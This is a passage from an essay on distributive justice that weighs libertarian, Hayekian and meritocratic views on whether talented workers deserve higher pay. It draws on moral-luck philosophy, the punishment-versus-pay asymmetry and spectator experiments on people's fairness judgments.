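Nozick's theory is only an outline. He does not say exactly what makes an acquisition just, and he knew of no thorough account of how to put right past injustice. The lack of such an account matters because conquest, slavery and fraud have shaped who owns what in most countries. He accepts that his theory cannot condemn any particular scheme of welfare payments unless it is clear that past injustice could not justify it. He writes in the same book that, where records are poor, a rough remedy might even be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which is close to Rawls's difference principle. He thinks this remedy may well be implausible, but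 he allows that past wrongs might justify a larger state for a time.

### Wilt Chamberlain's quarters

Nozick's main argument against patterns lets readers choose whatever distribution they think is just. Suppose they choose equality, and everyone has 10,000 dollars. Wilt Chamberlain, the great basketball player of the time, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over the season a million people each drop a quarter into a box with his name on it. He now has 260,000 dollars, and each fan has 9,999.75. The argument runs like this:

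1. The original distribution was just, because the reader chose it.
2. People were therefore entitled to their money and could spend it as they liked.
3. A million of them freely gave 25 cents to Chamberlain.
4. People who stayed at home still have their just shares, and they had no claim on the fans' quarters before the season.
5. So the new distribution is just, although it is very unequal.

To restore equality, the government would have to take the 250,000 dollars and give every fan a quarter back, so Chamberlain would have played for nothing. Nozick concludes that a government can maintain a pattern of distribution only by constantly interfering in people's lives. Even if it met everyone's needs, a socialist state would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". The argument also applies to meritocracy, since fans might upset a distribution based on merit by giving their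 quarters to a mediocre player with a charming smile.

The fourth step is open to doubt. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) objects that a trade between two people may make others worse off. It says that Nozick does not address this, but he raises it in a footnote, where he asks whether a transfer might change a third party's options and denies that envy could ground a claim of justice. Third parties may have reasons other than envy to object, however. The people who stayed at home still have 10,000 dollars, but Chamberlain can now outbid them for a house by the sea, and his children may start life far ahead of theirs. These effects are small when one basketball player is rich, but they would matter if thousands were.

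The second step assumes that people with a just share have an unlimited right to pass it on. Rawls could reply that just rules would include a tax on high incomes, announced in advance. Fans could still give Chamberlain their quarters, and he would know that he would keep, say, 15 cents of each. Nozick anticipates something like this, and says that a defender of such background institutions might accept his argument in its proper place, but that institutions which did not grow out of people's voluntary actions need a justification. Thomas Pogge, in *An egalitarian law of peoples* (1994), gives the Rawlsian answer that a free market without redistribution is also one set of institutions among others, on the same footing as Rawls's, rather than a natural starting point.

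Pogge seems to be right. The courts that enforce Chamberlain's contract are as much a public arrangement as the tax office. The example shows that strict equality would greatly restrict people's freedom, but not which rules of ownership a society should start with.

### Who owns the benefits of talent

Nozick also argues directly from talent to income. He holds that people are entitled to their natural abilities, whether or not they deserve them, and that anyone entitled to something is entitled to whatever comes from it by legitimate means. People's holdings come from their abilities in this way, so they are entitled to their holdings. He adds that even desert need not rest on things that are themselves deserved. Rawls accepts that Ada has a right to her abilities, but he would dispute what counts as legitimate means. Her 60 comes from her abilities together with a market, and the rules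 of that market may include a tax, so Nozick needs a separate reason for leaving the tax out.

One reason, from Nozick, is that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". If Ada earns 60 in six hours and the state takes 10 for Ben, on this view it has made her work an hour for him. Nozick asks why a man who works longer to buy a cinema ticket should have to help the needy, when a man who is happy watching sunsets need not. Ada could avoid the tax, unlike forced labour, by taking the easy job, but Nozick answers that the state still uses threats to limit her choices. However, every property law does that, including the one that stops Ben from taking Ada's goods. The threat wrongs Ada only if the full 60 was already hers, which is the point in dispute.

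Nozick objects that treating talents as a common asset uses gifted people for other people's ends. Rawls said his principles rule out treating people as means to one another's welfare. Nozick answers that this is true only if we distinguish very sharply between people and their talents, and he doubts that any coherent idea of a person would then be left. If Ada's quickness, humour and patience all belong to the common stock, little of Ada is left to respect. He compares the gifted person to a horse harnessed to a wagon, which never has to move but must pull the wagon if it does. He also asks why a society that treated talents as common property would not charge Ada for leaving hers unused.

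Rawlsians reply, as Rawls did, that people share the benefit of having different talents, not the people who have them. This answers the charge that Rawls would conscript the talented, but the comparison with the horse still has some force, since Ada does have to help Ben if she takes the demanding job. Unlike the horse, though, which gets nothing out of the journey, Ada gets 20 a day more than she would in the easy job.

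Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *More on Talents* grants that Rawls does not want to force anyone to use a talent, but denies that luck in talent gives the talented a duty to compensate others. It still supports taxes for public goods and a safety net, out of humanity and not as compensation. Cohen (1986), in *Self Ownership*, describes a stricter view. If people own themselves and resources are unequal, private property can become unequal without limit, and taking someone's property to reduce the inequality is the same kind of outrage as taking his arm, though a lesser one.

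### Hayek on value and merit

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek defended markets without relying on Nozick's theory of rights. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek uses "merit" to mean praiseworthy conduct, which has more to do with effort and self-denial than with ability. In this sense Ada and Ben, who try equally hard, have equal merit.

Hayek argues that a free market pays people for the value of their work to others, which has no necessary connection with merit. A quick mind or a fine voice is valuable whether or not its owner deserves credit for it. He thinks we would not want pay to follow merit even if it could, because we want people to be as useful as possible with as little pain as possible. He mentions a pianist who reportedly said he would perform even if he had to pay for the privilege. The pianist's enjoyment doesn't make his concerts less valuable to his listeners.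 High pay also helps people see where their efforts are worth making, which is especially important when nobody knows what will succeed. If all the honest researchers who looked for a new drug shared the reward, somebody would have to decide who was allowed to look.

Hayek also argues that nobody can judge merit. An official would need to know what each person knew, how confident and energetic they were, and how much effort they had to make. Hayek calls the belief that anyone could know all this a "colossal presumption". People whose income depended on such judgments would do what the authorities thought they should, which he considers the opposite of freedom. He does not object to a manager promoting the staff she thinks best, as long as many employers compete and no single scale of merit governs the whole society.

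These are good arguments against a state that tries to pay people for effort. They are weaker against Mulligan, who bases desert on contribution. In *What's Wrong with Libertarianism*, he argues that the lack of information is an objection to central planning, not to rewarding merit, and that meritocrats should not use planning if it tracks merit badly. The arguments are weaker still against a simple tax, because an official can take 10 of Ada's 60 without knowing how hard she tried.

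Hayek, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), expects even modest attempts to impose a fair pattern of pay to lead towards totalitarianism, because the more people's incomes depend on the government, the more they demand that it make incomes fair. This pressure may be real, but Sweden has had high taxes for decades and people there still choose their own jobs.

The same book argues that the shares people get in a market would often be very unjust if someone had handed them out, but nobody did. It compares this to one disaster after another striking the same family, which we may feel is unjust even though nobody is to blame. The comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody intends Ben in particular to earn 30, but a parliament can foresee roughly how a tax law will affect low-paid workers and can choose a different one.

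### If people believed that pay matched merit

Hayek also warns against believing that a high income proves merit and a low income proves the lack of it. He thinks a society that believed this would probably be much more unbearable for those who failed than one that admitted that success and merit often have little to do with each other. A cleaner on a low wage can now tell herself, often correctly, that her pay reflects how many people can do her job. She would lose that consolation if everyone thought her pay measured her merit.

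Nozick makes a related point with the example of a man in a remote mountain village who makes 15 of 150 basketball shots while everyone else makes one. The man thinks he is very good until a professional arrives. We judge ourselves by comparison, and Nozick suggests that some inequalities hurt because people think the person above them deserves to be there. Neither writer offers evidence for these psychological guesses, which are reasons to expect unhappiness in a meritocracy, not injustice. But they count against recommending meritocracy as a way to make unequal pay easier to accept.

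### What Ada and Ben may agree to

A libertarian does not pick one of the three schemes of pay, because the figures alone don't show which is fair.

| How it came about | Ada | Ben | Libertarian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers freely pay each of them | 60 | 30 | Just |
| Ada then gives Ben 10 | 50 | 40 | Just |
| The state takes 10 from Ada for Ben | 50 | 40 | Unjust |
| They agreed beforehand to pool their earnings | 45 | 45 | Just |

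This assumes that neither of them holds anything because of past injustice. A case that troubled Mulligan is easy for libertarians. If a thousand other people learned to do Ada's job and the price of her work fell to 40, she would be entitled to 40, and libertarians would not have to explain why she had become less deserving. But if Ben's customers all went elsewhere and he earned nothing, he would have no claim of justice to anyone's help. Nozick would leave him to other people's generosity. A libertarian who finds this unacceptable needs something like the safety net, and must then accept that not all such taxes are unjust.

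Nozick compares people in Ben's position to a man whose sweetheart marries someone cleverer and better-looking. The winner did not earn his intelligence or his looks, but nobody thinks others must pay for the loser's cosmetic surgery and extra lessons. Nozick admits that a person with better opportunities can stand in someone else's way, as Ada does if she and Ben apply for the same job, and that this feels unfair. His example shows that someone may benefit from unearned intelligence without wronging anyone. The example is less helpful about jobs, because most of us think people may choose a husband, but not a bus driver, for any reason they like.

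### Hiring relatives and rejecting races

Meritocrats object that libertarians give employers almost the same freedom as the bride. If the job belongs to the owner of the firm, he may give it to his nephew instead of Ada, or refuse to consider Black applicants. Mulligan adds the case of Dudley, who is stupid, lazy and wicked but richer than the brilliant and hard-working Rudolph because he inherited more. If Dudley's parents gave him the money freely, a libertarian sees no injustice.

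Libertarians usually reply that employers who turn away the best applicants lose out to competitors. Mulligan accepts that competition can drive out employers who dislike a race, but not those who practise statistical discrimination, which means judging applicants by their group's average. A firm may do this for profit when testing applicants is expensive. He cites an estimate that declining discrimination against women and Black people accounts for 15 to 20 percent of the growth in American output per person since 1960, which suggests that competition had left a great deal of talent unused. Competition can even reward prejudice, as in the widget factory, where the owner makes more money by hiring John because racist workers would produce less alongside Daryl.

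Mulligan's deeper complaint is that rejecting the best applicant is wrong in itself, whatever happens to profits, and he would ban nepotism in private firms. A libertarian can agree that a racist employer behaves badly and still deny that the law should force him to behave well, just as it does not force anyone to eat at a particular café. That distinction is reasonable when the applicant can easily find similar work elsewhere. If every firm in Ada's town kept its demanding jobs for the owners' relatives, however, she would be just as entitled to her talents but could earn only 30 a day with them.

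## Whether luck in one's talents cancels desert

Meritocrats' case for paying Ada more than Ben depends on her deserving her 60, a question libertarians can leave open. Critics of meritocracy usually reply that nobody can deserve the rewards of a talent that came by luck. But much else about Ada came by luck too. Her parents, for example, may have made her diligent and honest. If luck cancels her claim to high pay, it might also cancel a nurse's claim to thanks or a burglar's guilt.

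### Moral luck

Philosophers have studied this problem mainly in connection with blame. Kant thought that luck makes no difference to how good or bad a person is, and that a good will which achieved nothing would still shine like a jewel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out the general idea as the control principle, the principle that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that two people deserve the same judgment if they differ only in things that neither controls. Most of us apply the principle without thinking. If a woman steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her when you find out.

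In other cases we seem to let luck affect how much we blame people. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for a death. If no child appears, he has only a little carelessness to regret. He is equally careless in both cases and has no control over whether a child appears. Courts also punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. Nagel suggests that blame in such cases is roughly the fault multiplied by the harm.

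Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in 1976, expecting it to sound like a contradiction. It refers to cases in which we properly judge someone on something partly outside their control. His best-known example is a painter, modelled on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to devote himself to art. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will become great, but Williams thought that how he later feels about the decision will depend on whether he does. Nagel replied that these feelings may not be moral ones. If success doesn't allow the painter to justify himself to the family he left, luck has changed how he feels about his life but not whether he acted rightly. Still, the painter's case is closer to Ada's than the drivers' cases are, because he is gambling partly on whether he was born with talent.

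Nagel distinguishes four kinds of luck, and each has a counterpart in pay.

| Luck in | Nagel's example | A counterpart in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The child who runs into the road | A careless executive's company thrives by chance |
| Circumstances | A concentration camp officer who might have lived harmlessly in Argentina | A basketball player born after the invention of the game |
| Constitution | A man who can't help envying others | Ada's quick mind |
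| Causes | Earlier events that determine what someone chooses | Whatever led Ada to choose her career |

Talent is part of a person's constitution, which for Nagel includes their "inclinations, capacities, and temperament". Diligence is also part of it, at least to some extent, and this causes most of the difficulty discussed below.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman does not accept that moral luck exists. He holds that the driver who kills is responsible for more things than the other driver, but is no more to blame. Experiments reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give this view some support, since people who see both cases side by side tend to blame the two drivers equally. Mulligan takes a similar view of pay, ranking the brilliant but unlucky executive above the lucky fool. He therefore needs a reason to discount luck in results but not luck in talent.

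### The luck argument against desert

The argument that critics of desert usually take from Rawls, who himself probably claimed less, goes roughly like this in Mulligan's reconstruction:

1. A person deserves something on a certain basis only if the person also deserves to have that basis.
2. Nobody deserves to have what came to them by luck.
3. Every basis on which people claim to deserve things, including talent, character and effort, came to them by luck.
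4. So nobody deserves anything.

By this argument, Ada can't deserve 60 for her better work, because she did nothing to deserve the mind that made it better.

Even if the argument that luck cancels desert is sound, it doesn't show that Ada and Ben should have the same. If luck removes Ada's claim to deserve 60, it also removes any claim Ben has to deserve 45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two uses of the argument. The ambitious use is to argue that advantages for which people are not responsible are wrong, so justice requires us to remove them. The modest use is for people who already favour equality to answer the objection that redistribution takes away what people have earned, by replying that they didn't deserve it in the first place. The modest use is easier to defend, but it needs a separate argument for equality.

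"Came to them by luck" can mean wholly or partly by luck. Mulligan considers someone who bakes an apple pie and claims a slice. If the basis of the claim must have come *wholly* by luck, the third premise is false, since the baker decided to bake. If it need only have come *partly* by luck, the second premise is far too strong. The baker may be lucky to have a friend who picks apples, but that doesn't destroy the claim to a slice, though perhaps the friend should get one too. Mulligan concludes that a claim of desert loses force only to the extent that its basis came from luck. This is the fairest reading, but it still undermines Ada's claim to more than Ben gets, because the whole difference between them came from luck.

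A meritocrat might say that a talented person also worked hard to develop her gift. But by the first premise, she deserves credit for her effort only if she deserves the character that made her try, and the same question arises about whatever formed her character. Schmidtz (2008) remarks in *How to Deserve* that on this reasoning the possibility of our being deserving "ended with the big bang". The critic of high pay must either accept that conclusion or weaken the first premise, and a weaker premise must be chosen carefully if it is to rule out desert based on talent but allow desert based on effort.

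### Accepting that nobody deserves anything

The British philosopher Galen Strawson accepts a conclusion of this kind. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues as follows:

1. What you do for a reason depends on how you are mentally, for example on what you want and value.
2. So to be truly responsible for what you do, you must be truly responsible for how you are, at least in the respects that matter.
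3. To be responsible for that, you must have chosen to be that way, consciously and for reasons.
4. But you could make such a choice only if you already had some values to choose by, and you would have to be responsible for those as well.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson accepts that people can change. A lazy man can resolve to become industrious and succeed, but his wish to change and the strength of will that let him succeed came from who he already was. If a random event in his brain tipped the decision, he was merely lucky. Strawson concludes that it is as just to reward or punish people for their actions as for the natural colour of their hair. He reports that the argument convinced almost all the students with whom he discussed it.

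Strawson means something very strong by "true" responsibility, the kind that would make it at least intelligible for God to send some of us to eternal torment and others to eternal bliss. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, doubts that we ever thought we had it. Strawson says that the second step is part of common sense, but common sense also blames the driver who killed the child more than the one who didn't, so it gives evidence both for and against that step. The requirement is also oddly demanding. Even a being that had been choosing its own character forever would fail it, because the series of choices would need a starting point and could not have one.

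Hartman's most useful suggestion is that the second step looks attractive because we think of people like JoJo, an example invented by the American philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who brings him up to share his values, and as an adult he has people tortured on a whim. Many of us hesitate to hold him fully responsible, apparently because he didn't choose his upbringing. But nobody chooses their upbringing, and JoJo differs from other people because his damaged his ability to see why torture is wrong. Other people's upbringing gave them that ability, which was also luck, since a child can't choose to acquire the powers that choosing requires. Luck can therefore make responsibility possible as well as destroy it. On Hartman's view, children become slightly responsible when they can first understand reasons and act on them, and more so as their own choices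 begin to shape them.

This shows that we can ask whether someone can understand reasons and act on them without asking where that ability came from. It does not refute Strawson on ultimate responsibility, which may well be impossible. But the ability to understand and act on reasons seems to be enough responsibility for settling wages, which doesn't require the kind that would make someone deserve heaven. A reader who still sides with Strawson could support paying Ada more to attract her into useful work, as Rawls would, but could not say that she deserved it.

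### Whether Ada must deserve her talent first

Nozick in effect rejects the first premise when he says that the foundations of desert need not be deserved "all the way down." Alan Zaitchik, another American philosopher, argued in 1977 that an argument must be mistaken if it makes it impossible for anyone to deserve anything, whatever they do. Both are probably right, but their points leave open which undeserved traits desert can rest on. Someone could accept both and still hold that desert may rest on undeserved effort but not on undeserved talent.

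In a 1979 article, George Sher did more to locate the mistake. He pointed out that nobody has done anything to deserve being born or having breathable air, and that nobody could achieve anything without them. If the first premise were true, those facts alone would make desert impossible. Sher therefore tried a weaker principle, that an undeserved advantage counts against someone's claim to get more than another person only if the other person lacks that advantage. Under this principle, breathable air no longer affects the comparison, because Ben has it too.

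Sher then asked whether people who make less effort lack the ability to make more. Some people may find it easier to work hard, but it doesn't follow that the rest can't. A student who is easily distracted can go to the library, or ask a friend to check on him every hour. If he could have tried as hard as the top student but didn't, her ability to try is not an advantage he lacked. This argument is convincing for most people most of the time. It is much less convincing for someone with severe depression, who may have been unable to do more and so, by Sher's principle, may have lacked an advantage that others had.

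The same principle works against Ada. She and Ben try equally hard, so only talent separates them, and the principle discounts that sort of advantage. In many jobs a slower person can catch up by working harder, but Ben would then have to do more than Ada for the same reward, and perhaps no amount of effort would get him from 30 to 60. Sher's defence of desert therefore works well for the hard-working but offers little support to those who are merely gifted.

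Schmidtz argues that people can deserve good fortune because of what they do after receiving it. A woman who gets a job over equally good candidates may have done nothing to deserve it by the time she is appointed, but she can come to deserve it by doing it well. Similarly, Ada could not have earned her talent before she was born, but she can do justice to it now. This is an attractive view of good fortune, but it gives no reason to pay Ada more than Ben, who works as hard as she does and does just as much justice to his smaller talent.

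### Admiring skill without asking where it came from

David Hume would have thought much of this irrelevant, because he saw no deep difference between talents and virtues. He held that we approve of wit, good sense, patience and courage for the same reason, because they are useful or agreeable to the people who have them or to others. He answered the objection that nobody can help being clever or stupid by arguing that many virtues and vices are just as involuntary. A bad-tempered man, for example, can hardly make himself calm. Nagel similarly notes that we think less of an envious man even if he congratulates his rivals warmly and never harms them.

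David Miller applied a similar thought to desert. A violinist deserves applause because she played well and meant to, and the audience need not find out whether she inherited her ear for pitch. But Miller requires that the performance be under her control. Luck that comes between a person's ability and the result, which he calls integral luck, can weaken a claim of desert. This gives meritocrats a reason to treat integral luck differently from luck in talent, since the violinist produced the music however she came by her ability, while the careless executive's profits came from chance.

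Miller seems right that we can give people credit for what they do with an unearned gift, since otherwise hardly any prize would make sense. Nagel observes in a footnote that the Nobel Prize does not go to people who turn out to be wrong, however brilliant their reasoning, so even that prize depends on luck. But admiration is a poor guide to pay. Ben loses nothing when people admire Ada. When they divide the 90 they produce, though, each extra 10 for her is 10 less for him, and he can reasonably ask for a better reason than that her work is impressive. We also admire beauty, and Mulligan himself thinks handsome men do not deserve the extra pay they get for it.

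### Whether a person's genes are luck at all

Mulligan accepts that luck weakens desert but denies that natural talent is a matter of luck. He relies on the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who held in *Naming and Necessity* that Queen Elizabeth II could not have been born of different parents. Her life could have gone differently, but a woman who came from another egg and sperm would have been somebody else. Many philosophers accept this view, known as the essentiality of origin. Mulligan adds that something can be lucky only if it might have been otherwise. It isn't lucky, for example, that Bruce Springsteen is not an international trade agreement, because he could not have been one. Mulligan concludes that Ada was not lucky to get her genes, because she could not have had others.

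Mulligan illustrates this with a beauty contest. Kristen wins because of the looks she was born with, while another contestant owes hers to surgery paid for with an inheritance from a rich relative. The second woman might not have received the money, so her looks are partly luck and she may not deserve the tiara, but Kristen does. If he is right, the argument also defeats the view of Dworkin and the luck egalitarians that Ben's lower earning power is bad brute luck. Mulligan further claims that character and the capacity for effort are things that people *are*, not things they have, so it makes no sense to ask whether people deserve them. In support, he notes that schooling can improve a poor child's chances, whereas he thinks changing an embryo's genes would replace the child with somebody else.

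The argument infers too much about talents from a claim about origins. Kripke claims that Ada had to come from a particular egg and sperm, but not that every letter of her DNA had to be as it is. Suppose a copying error just after conception had altered one gene and made her slightly less intelligent. Her parents would still have had the same daughter, and she would have been unlucky. Mulligan allows that identity might come in degrees, but such a small change seems not to affect it.

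The Queen is also an awkward example for a meritocrat. If having her parents was not a matter of luck, it is not obvious why inheriting the crown was. Mulligan would say that her parents might have lost the throne, so her position was luck even if her parentage was not. But the same applies to talent, since what a talent earns could easily have been different.

Chess players' earnings, like basketball players', depend on public taste. Napoletano (2023), in *Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?*, notes that interest in chess surged after the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, and that strong players began to make money by broadcasting their games, although their ability had not changed. So even if Ada isn't lucky to have her talent, she is lucky to live in a society that pays 60 a day for it and in which few others can do the same work.

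Napoletano's other objection relies on the responsibility condition, that people deserve things only to the extent that they are responsible for what makes them deserving. This condition explains why we punish a man less for a crime he committed while hallucinating. It also explains why luck weakens desert, since nobody is responsible for what merely happens to them. But nobody is responsible for what could not have been otherwise either. So if the condition is right, it makes no difference to what Ada deserves whether she has her genes by luck or by necessity.

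Mulligan rejects the condition that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. He says that hardly anyone would take the tiara from Kristen on the grounds that the runner-up could not help being less beautiful, and he is right about beauty contests. He is less convincing when he says that the merits Daisy owes to her parents' money are not really about her, since it is hard to see whom else her grades and knowledge could be about. It is simpler to say that she is not responsible for the merits her parents bought, but then she is not responsible for those they passed on in their genes either. Mulligan might answer that it makes no sense to speak of responsibility for one's own nature, but Napoletano points out that a statement can be necessarily false and still make sense, as "two plus two equals five" does.

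These are good objections to Mulligan, but Napoletano's condition also needs limits. He says desert weakens because our merits depend causally on talents for which we are not responsible. Our efforts also depend on things for which we are not responsible, so if dependence is enough, the condition leads back to Strawson. A safer condition requires a person to be responsible for what she did, but not for everything that made it possible. Ada then meets the condition for a day's work, which she chose to do and did well, but not for the gap between her work and Ben's, because neither of them did anything to produce it.

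### Effort as the only basis

If people control their effort and not their talent, perhaps they deserve rewards for effort alone. This view would preserve desert while removing the unfairness of the natural lottery. It also fits the common feeling that a child who worked hard for a C may deserve more praise than one who got an A without trying.

Effort is hard to separate from talent, however. A child who is quick at sums enjoys getting them right and does more of them. A slower child may work for an hour, get most of them wrong and give up. By fifteen the first child seems much more hard-working, partly because of her talent. Sher may still be right that the slower child could have kept going, but it would have been harder for him.

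It is unclear how to measure effort when judging desert. Suppose that one man wakes up full of energy and works eight hours without noticing, while another has to force himself through six. If we measure effort by hours, the first man deserves more, partly because of his constitution. If we measure it by struggle, the second may deserve more, and the first would deserve more than he does now if he found his work exhausting.

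Even with an agreed measure, we could not say how much of a person's output came from effort. Suppose Ada works a third longer each day than Ben and produces 80 to his 30, a gap of 50. She would be 30 ahead with her talent and Ben's hours, and 10 ahead with Ben's talent and her longer hours. Together these account for 40 of the 50, and the other 10 exists only because a talented person did the extra work. Shapley's method would split that 10 evenly between talent and effort, but this is a convention for dividing totals and does not establish what Ada is responsible for.

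So luck is a problem for effort too. Anyone who thinks that all luck cancels desert has to discount whatever temperament, encouragement and talent contribute to effort. Nagel warned that if we subtract in this way, the part of a person that we can properly judge shrinks "to an extensionless point". Anyone who tolerates some luck in the basis of desert can count effort, but then can't dismiss skill merely because luck played a part in it. The remaining argument for favouring effort is that people can usually try harder when they have a reason to, which is why it makes sense to criticise a lazy colleague and not a slow one. This argument supports extra pay for Ada's extra hours, probably at more than Ben's hourly rate because her work is useful to more people or worth more to them, but it doesn't determine the rate.

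### Punishment and pay

Most people who doubt that Ada deserves her premium still believe that burglars deserve punishment. Rawls held both views, and Michael Sandel's objection to him applies to anyone who does. A violent man did not choose his temper any more than Ada chose her brain, so if luck cancels her desert, it should also cancel his.

Luck affects punishment in practice. A would-be murderer gets a shorter sentence if his victim survives because he happens to trip, and the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why this accident should count in favour of someone who may be as dangerous and wicked as a successful murderer. The Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drafted as a pattern for state laws, recommends the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes. But that reform would remove only luck in results, not luck in character, and hardly anyone wants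 to acquit people because they were born with bad tempers.

Samuel Scheffler gives the best-known reason for treating pay differently from punishment. In his view distributive justice is holistic, meaning that the fairness of one person's share always depends on the fairness of everyone's shares. What Ada can contribute, and what it is worth, depends on what others do, and whatever she gets is no longer available to Ben. A court deciding whether a man deserves punishment looks at what he did, not at how society has divided its goods. Matravers, in *Mad, Bad, or Faulty?*, gives an example that supports Scheffler's view. If a country grows too much food, a just government may pay farmers to leave their fields idle, so a hard-working farmer who carries on could rightly end up with less than his idle neighbour. We may still admire his diligence, but it doesn't determine what income he should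 have.

Matravers doubts, however, that punishment is so different. A quick temper is a handicap in a peaceful society but might not be one in a war, just as low intelligence is a handicap in a modern economy but might matter little elsewhere. Rawls thought that justice requires us to share one another's fate, and so not to let natural differences decide people's incomes. Matravers asks why we should then let them decide who goes to prison. He also denies that each crime has a single fitting penalty, since whether a murderer deserves twenty years depends on what the courts give other murderers and on what else the country needs to spend money on. He thinks wrongdoers deserve criticism, as people who do good deserve praise, but that the length of a prison sentence, like the amount of pay, depends on the whole system. In "Against the Asymmetry of Desert" (2003), the American philosopher Jeffrey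 Moriarty also rejects the double standard, arguing that the usual objections to desert in pay either fail or apply to punishment as well.

Matravers and Moriarty have a strong case against the sweeping form of the luck argument. Someone who says that Ada deserves nothing for her work because she did not choose her character must also say that the burglar deserves nothing for his crime. Scheffler's point about shares does not answer this objection, because it concerns the size of the reward and not whether luck cancels desert.

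A narrower argument avoids the objection. Suppose that a stranger insults two men in a pub. Hal, who is placid, laughs. Gus, who has a violent temper, breaks the stranger's nose. Walking away was harder for Gus than for Hal, and a court might take that into account, but Gus could have walked away, so he deserves blame. If a brain tumour had made it impossible, we would excuse him. Under the strictest form of the control principle, he would be excused even without a tumour, because he did not choose his temper, but we ordinarily consider only whether he could have acted differently.

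The same test applies to pay. Ben could not have produced 60, so in this respect he is more like the man with the tumour than like Gus. Saying that he deserves less than Ada would hold against him something he could not change. A lazy man as gifted as Ada is more like Gus, because he could have worked and chose not to. One can therefore consistently hold that burglars deserve punishment, that people who work deserve credit and that the idle deserve less than the diligent, while denying that the gifted deserve more than the ungifted who try as hard.

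A meritocrat can object that low pay is not a punishment. Nobody accuses Ben of anything by paying him 30, just as nobody accuses the runners who lose a race. Praise also seems to require less control than blame, since we applaud a gifted violinist but do not reproach a tone-deaf one. This reply is fair if Ada's reward is a medal, but weaker if it is money that could have gone to Ben. He can accept that nobody is blaming him and still ask why he should have less.

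## What people judge fair when talent brings higher pay

Philosophers who disagree about whether Ada deserves more than Ben often say that ordinary moral judgment supports their view. Rawls called it one of "the fixed points of our considered judgments" that nobody deserves their place in the distribution of natural gifts. Rakowski, a strict luck egalitarian, called much the same idea "uncontroversial". Miller, who defends desert, cites surveys in which large majorities want to divide the proceeds of joint work according to desert.

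Both sides want this support because they think a theory of justice should be tested partly against people's own judgments. Rawls compared such a theory to a grammar. A linguist looks for rules that sort sentences as native speakers do, and Rawls looked for principles that match the judgments we make when we are thinking impartially. If a principle and a judgment conflict, we give up whichever we trust less and continue until the two fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Miller thinks a theory should state more clearly the principles people already hold, so evidence about their beliefs should help to justify or undermine it. Neither thinks a vote could settle what is just, but either would lose part of his case if he were wrong about what people believe.

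### A singer, a juggler and an abstract question

In *Is Desert in the Details?*, the philosophers Freiman and Nichols suspected that people's answers depend on how the question is put. They asked one group to suppose that some people earn more than others purely because of their genes. A second group read about two jazz singers, Amy and Beth, who practise equally hard. Beth was born with a better voice, so she draws bigger audiences and earns more. A third group read a similar story about two jugglers, Al and Bill, in which Bill has better natural coordination. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the genetically lucky deserved the extra money, and how far they agreed that it was fair.

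| Who earns more | "They deserve it" | "It is fair" |
|---|---|---|
| People with genetic advantages | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Beth the singer | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| Bill the juggler | 4.86 | 5.50 |

People rejected the general claim but accepted the particular ones, though only weakly in Beth's case. The published statistics fit a sample of only 46 people, with 18 answering the abstract question and 14 responding to each story. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance even in so small a sample, but the averages are imprecise.

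The stories also differ from the abstract question in substance. Beth practises, sings and draws a crowd, while all we know about the people in the abstract question is that they have good genes and more money. The two sets of answers need not conflict, because someone could consistently think that nobody deserves money just for having good genes and that Beth deserves hers for singing well with the voice she was born with. Economists have collected much more evidence about whether people draw this distinction.

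### Dividing other people's money

Most of these economists use the spectator method. They recruit workers, usually online, to do a short task, then pair them up and provisionally give one more than the other. A third person, the spectator, learns why the pay is unequal and can move money between the two. Unlike an answer to a survey, this decision can change what real people are paid. The spectator gains nothing either way, so greed doesn't get mixed up with fairness as it does when people divide their own money.

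Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, used this method with about 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. In each pair, one worker had 6 dollars and the other had nothing. Some spectators learned that luck had decided who got the money, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. For the rest, luck had again decided, but transferring money between the workers used some of it up.

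They measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their incomes divided by the total. It is 0 if both have the same income and 1 if one has everything. Americans left an average coefficient of 0.43 across the three situations, and Norwegians left 0.24. With 6 dollars to share, that means a split of about $4.30 and $1.70 in America, and $3.70 and $2.30 in Norway.

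In both countries spectators accepted far more inequality when it came from productivity than when it came from luck, and the cost of moving money made almost no difference. The most common view in each, which the economists call meritocratic, accepts gaps due to productivity and rejects gaps due to luck. It accounted for 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians. The countries differed mainly in the other two groups, with more Americans leaving both kinds of gap alone and more Norwegians removing both. The economists call these groups libertarian and egalitarian, but the labels only describe what people did with 6 dollars and don't imply that they hold the corresponding political philosophy.

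People who expect to do well seem to tolerate more inequality. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, tested 271 MBA students at Cornell, an elite American university. Most of the students wanted to become managers, and the researchers expected them to be among the top 1 percent of earners. When moving money was costly, each dollar the students took from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents. The table compares the inequality the students left with what the American public left in the earlier experiment.

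| Who divided the money | Gap due to luck | Gap due to performance | Gap due to luck, costly to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 0.36 | about 0.56 | almost the same as for luck |
| MBA students | 0.43 | about 0.62 | about 0.63 |

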